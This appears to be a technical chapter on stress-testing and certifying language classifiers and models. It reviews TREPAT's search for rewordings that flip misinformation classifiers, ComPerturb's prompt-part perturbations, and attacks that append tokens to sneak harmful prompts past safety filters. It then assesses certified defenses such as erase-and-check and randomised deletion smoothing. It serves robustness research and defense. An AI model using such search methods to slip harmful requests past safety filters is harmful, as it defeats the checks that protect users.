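TREPAT, a program Przybyła and colleagues built to test misinformation classifiers, extracts separate edits from a language model's rewordings and runs a beam search over them. It scores each variant by how far it lowers the classifier's probability for the original verdict, keeps the best five, and adds another edit to each. It stops when the verdict changes. If it runs out of edits first, it has the language model reword the best variant so far. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each kind of search changed a BERT classifier's verdict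 within 50 attempts.

| Text (average length) | Greedy, words ranked | Greedy, words in random order | Beam search over words | TREPAT, whole rewordings | TREPAT, separate edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| Claims with evidence (41 words) | 30.9 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Twitter threads (320 words) | 5.3 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
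| News articles (709 words) | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 18.5 |

Ranking 709 words takes 709 attempts, so the greedy search used up its 50 before replacing anything, and the zeros for news articles are not evidence that the classifier is robust. A tester who ran only that search would have reported that the classifier never fails, even though rewording the whole text fooled it on 30% of the articles. When Przybyła and colleagues allowed 250 attempts, the beam search over words began to show an advantage.

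Whole rewordings succeeded most often but changed the meaning more. On the propaganda task, they scored 0.54 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well meaning was preserved, compared with 0.71 for separate edits. Two linguists compared a sample of TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best rival search. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. One rival search replaced "Guardian", the name of a newspaper, with "forward".

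These results are from 2024, and the searches targeted classifiers rather than chat models. They also needed the classifier's exact probabilities, so someone who learns only that a platform rejected a post would have much less to guide the next attempt.

### Changing one part of a prompt at a time

A tester can also narrow the search by looking for the most fragile part of a prompt. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides prompts into five parts: the role given to the model, the directive (the main instruction), additional information, the output format, and examples. Its method, ComPerturb, changes one part at a time. It can insert symbols, swap in synonyms, delete words, rewrite a sentence, or delete the whole part.

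The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on medical questions, translation from Latin, a password puzzle and programming. An attack counted as successful if the output was wrong. The table shows unfiltered results averaged over all models and tasks. "Small edits" covers the four operations that keep the part in place.

| Part changed | Wrong after small edits | Wrong after deleting the part |
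|---|---|---|
| Role | 52.3% | 53.4% |
| Directive | 60.3% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 55.3% | 61.8% |
| Output format | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Control | 54.5% | 61.4% |

The control row is the baseline for the others. Its edits avoid the parts that carry meaning, but more than half of the outputs were wrong, presumably because the models often fail these tasks anyway. Small edits to the directive caused about 6 percentage points more errors than the control edits. Edits to the additional information, which Zheng and colleagues also describe as vulnerable, differed from the control by less than one point. Edits to the role, the format and the examples caused slightly fewer errors than the control.

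In the annotated prompts, the directive contains the question itself, so a model could hardly answer without it. The 84.7% for deleting the directive is therefore not evidence of fragility.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that changes to meaning do more damage than surface changes. But in the unfiltered results for the directive, inserted symbols caused about as many errors (60.4%) as synonyms (59.7%) or rewritten sentences (59.9%).

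ComPerturb's filter also favours damaging edits. It keeps the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity rose most. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is usually low for fluent writing, so these prompts are likely to be the least fluent, even though Zheng and colleagues present the filter as a way to keep altered prompts plausible. On programming, the filtered method reached an average best rate of 65.8%, compared with 36.5% for an earlier method, but the unfiltered control edits already had an error rate of at least 40% on every model. ComPerturb therefore offers reasonable evidence that the directive matters most, but weak evidence about how often a plausible edit would cause a failure.

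### When two harmless edits make a harmful one

A search becomes more powerful when it can chain operators, but the result then depends on their order, as in Tran's "HelloWorld" example. A tester who reports a chain therefore has to state its order. With 68 operators, there are 4,556 ordered pairs of different operators.

Two operators that each preserve a task can also break it together. Suppose the Mill Lane request ended with these constraints:

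> Give the hours. Put the hours in bold. Name the day.

A paraphrase might change the second constraint to "Put them in bold", which still clearly refers to the hours. A reordering might move the second constraint to the end, which is also harmless if the constraint still says "the hours". If the tester applies both changes, the list becomes: "Give the hours. Name the day. Put them in bold." This may mean that the day has to be bold too. If the tester reordered first, the paraphraser would work from the new order and could keep "the hours" to avoid the ambiguity.

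Repeated edits to the same words can also gradually change their meaning. "The supply will be off" can become "The supply will be cut", and a second synonym operator can turn "cut" into "reduced". Each step looks acceptable next to the one before it, but the final version implies that residents will still have some water, which the original rules out. TREPAT avoids this error by applying an edit only where no earlier edit has changed the text.

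A tester should therefore compare the final text with the original instead of checking each step. Tran's same-meaning rates apply only to single edits, not to chains. If each edit had an independent 95% chance of preserving the task, a chain of five would preserve it only 77% of the time. Edit sizes also add up, so two edits of at most three tokens each can leave a text six tokens away from the original.

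### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

A certificate avoids searching through the attacker's possible texts. The simplest kind for language models comes from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It protects a safety filter, which labels prompts as harmful or safe, against an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. The procedure, called erase-and-check, has three steps:

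1. Set *d*, the largest number of added tokens to guard against.
2. Run the filter on the prompt and on every text that remains after deleting up to *d* tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these texts.

If the attacker added at most *d* tokens, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the original prompt. If the filter flags the original prompt, the procedure will therefore reject the attacked one. This holds regardless of which tokens the attacker chose or how long they searched.

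The guarantee is easy to measure without running any attacks, because the procedure's accuracy on attacked versions of harmful prompts can't fall below the filter's accuracy on the originals. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. One based on DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, flagged all 120 in its test set.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. The counts below are for *d* = 20 and a prompt that is 200 tokens long when it arrives.

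| Where the added tokens can be | How to count the checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 deletions, plus the prompt itself | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 200 single tokens, 199 pairs, and so on down to 181 blocks of 20, plus the prompt | 3,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every way to choose up to 20 of the 200 tokens | Over 10²⁷ |

At a million checks per second, the last row would take more than 50 trillion years, so Kumar and colleagues tested scattered tokens only with much smaller limits. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking a prompt took 4.6 seconds for up to four scattered tokens, 28 seconds for up to six, and 0.3 seconds for a single block of up to 30 tokens.

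Each extra check could also wrongly flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each remainder with an independent probability of 0.1%, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 98% after 3,811. Real errors are far from independent because the remainders are similar. After Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on harmless prompts with missing pieces, it still labelled 98.3% of harmless prompts correctly with blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, became less accurate as the number of checks grew.

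Checking only some of the remainders saves time but loses the guarantee. In the version for added endings, checking a random 30% of the remainders caught more than 90% of prompts altered by one well-known automatic attack. Without any deletions, the same attack got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter by adding 20 tokens. The 90% figure applies only to that attack, and a different one might get more prompts through.

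Erase-and-check's 100% figure applies only to attacks that add tokens. If the attacker rewords the harmful request, deleting tokens cannot restore the original. The method also doesn't stop someone from adding text to a harmless prompt to get it rejected, although few users would want to do that.

### Voting over shortened copies

Covering replaced or removed tokens requires another method. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies a classifier against any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within a given edit distance. It adapts randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. *RS-Del* makes each copy by deleting each token independently with probability *p*.

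Let *μ* be the probability that a random copy of the original text gets the winning label. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* tokens. To compare the two texts, delete the same positions from both. With probability *pʳ*, this removes all *r* changed tokens. The two copies are then identical and must get the same label. Their labels can differ only in the remaining 1 − *pʳ* of cases, so for the changed text the probability of the winning label is at least

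*μ* − (1 − *pʳ*)

The label still wins if this is more than one half. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius, the largest number of edits that provably can't change the verdict:

*r* = log(3/2 − *μ*) / log *p*, rounded down

Insertions and deletions shift token positions, so Huang and colleagues match the copies using the longest sequence of tokens that both texts share. Substitutions are the worst case, and the same formula covers all three kinds of edit.

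For example, let *p* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.99. With six edits, the bound is 0.99 − 1 + 0.9⁶ = 0.521, which is high enough to guarantee that the verdict doesn't change. With seven, it is 0.468, which is too low to guarantee this. The radius is therefore 6.

A long text has too many possible copies for a tester to compute *μ* exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. If all 1,000 sampled copies get the same label, for instance, the tester can be 95% confident that *μ* is at least 0.997. The certificate then holds with 95% confidence.

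Huang and colleagues tried the method on a malware detector, treating each byte of a program file as a token. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows when every copy gets the same label.

| Share deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no certificate) | 98.9% | – | – |
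| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The medians are almost as large as the formula permits, so a better classifier would hardly raise them. Raising them requires deleting more of the input, and a program file can still be classified after losing that much. At the 99.5% setting, the median radius is 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. But the Mill Lane notice has only 33 words, and deleting 90% of them leaves about three, too few for anyone to find the hours.

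### Radii for text

*CERT-ED (2024)* applied the same theorem to text classification. Long texts keep their topic after heavy deletion better than short ones, so a single deletion rate rarely suits a whole collection of texts. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the rate depend on the length of the text. They had to extend the proof because an attacker who adds or removes tokens also changes the deletion rate.

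On four language tasks, they report certified regions up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than before, with little or no loss of accuracy. The region is the set of all texts within the certified radius. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of texts in the region by roughly a million, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to about five more edits. This is a real gain when the starting point is a handful of edits, but a much smaller one than "30 orders of magnitude" sounds.

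*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a certificate without random copies, by calculating how much a single edit can change a classifier's scores. Let *g* be the margin, the winning label's score minus the runner-up's, and let *G* be the most that one edit can change it. The winning label can't change until the edits have reduced the margin to zero, so the certified radius is at least *g*/*G*, rounded down. If *G* is 1 and the margin is 2.4, no two edits can change the label.

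To find *G*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a limit for each layer of the network and multiply the limits. They also train the classifier to keep the product at 1. The certificate is certain rather than probable. Computing it takes only one run of the classifier, which makes the method at least 10,000 times as fast as earlier ones.

But the radii are very small. On AG-News, a dataset of news texts sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and certified on 38.8% of texts for one edit and 13.9% for two. Each edit covers only one character, so one mistyped word could exceed the limit. The method also works only for convolutional networks, which have a simpler design than current language models.

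Several recent methods do target large language models, but they offer a different kind of guarantee. *CluCERT (2025)* first filters the input down to its core content, then uses randomised smoothing. It calculates the radius on the filtered text, so the result isn't comparable with a radius calculated on the original text. An attacker edits the full text, and an edit could also affect what the filter keeps.

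*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes that keep the meaning. It reports that such changes can shift a model's average output in a consistent direction, and that correcting for this shift raises the share of examples with a certificate. The correction needs no retraining or labelled answers. The guarantee is useful for users who mistype or reword at random, but it doesn't protect against someone who searches for a wording that fails.

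### Long rewordings, spliced documents and free text

The formula for randomised deletion shows why these certificates don't extend to larger operators. Reversing the three constraints in the Mill Lane request takes 12 edits on 15 words. For a radius of 12, *p*¹² must exceed one half, so *p* must be above 94%. Deletion at that rate would leave, on average, less than one word of the constraints. Yang and colleagues' rewriting of the medical note in more expressive language took 222 edits, nearly four times the note's length.

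Spliced documents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The bound is slightly more favorable if an attacker only inserts tokens. The winning label then keeps a share of at least *pʳμ*, because with probability *pʳ* the deletion removes everything the attacker added. For an inserted page of 500 tokens, the guarantee still requires deleting more than 99.86% of the text, which would shrink a context of 1,000 tokens to one or two.

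Erase-and-check can handle longer additions when the added text forms one block. For a block of up to 500 tokens in a context of 2,000, it needs 875,251 checks, a large but finite number. But it is unsuited to prompt injection because it is designed to detect harm in the original text, where it is enough for the safety filter to flag the text left after any one erasure. In an injection, the harmful text is the addition. One of the erasures leaves the clean context, but the procedure cannot identify which one.

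Free text adds another obstacle, because voting requires answers that a program can count. Two summaries of the water notice may both be correct without sharing a sentence. A tester could instead vote on a yes-or-no fact about the output, such as whether an agent tried to send an email. Voting would still be slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples take 28 hours. The paper studies how the radius depends on the number of samples, so that testers can use fewer, but it certifies only changes to images. The 2026 work on random changes also leaves long answers to future work.

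A larger radius isn't always better, either. Huang and colleagues point out that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word would have to give all three the same label, and at least one label would be wrong. In the water notice, changing "9 am" to "8 am" takes one edit and should change the answer. Some earlier certificates avoid this problem by allowing only substitutions from a list of synonyms. Their guarantee then depends on the quality of the list and doesn't cover a reworded sentence.
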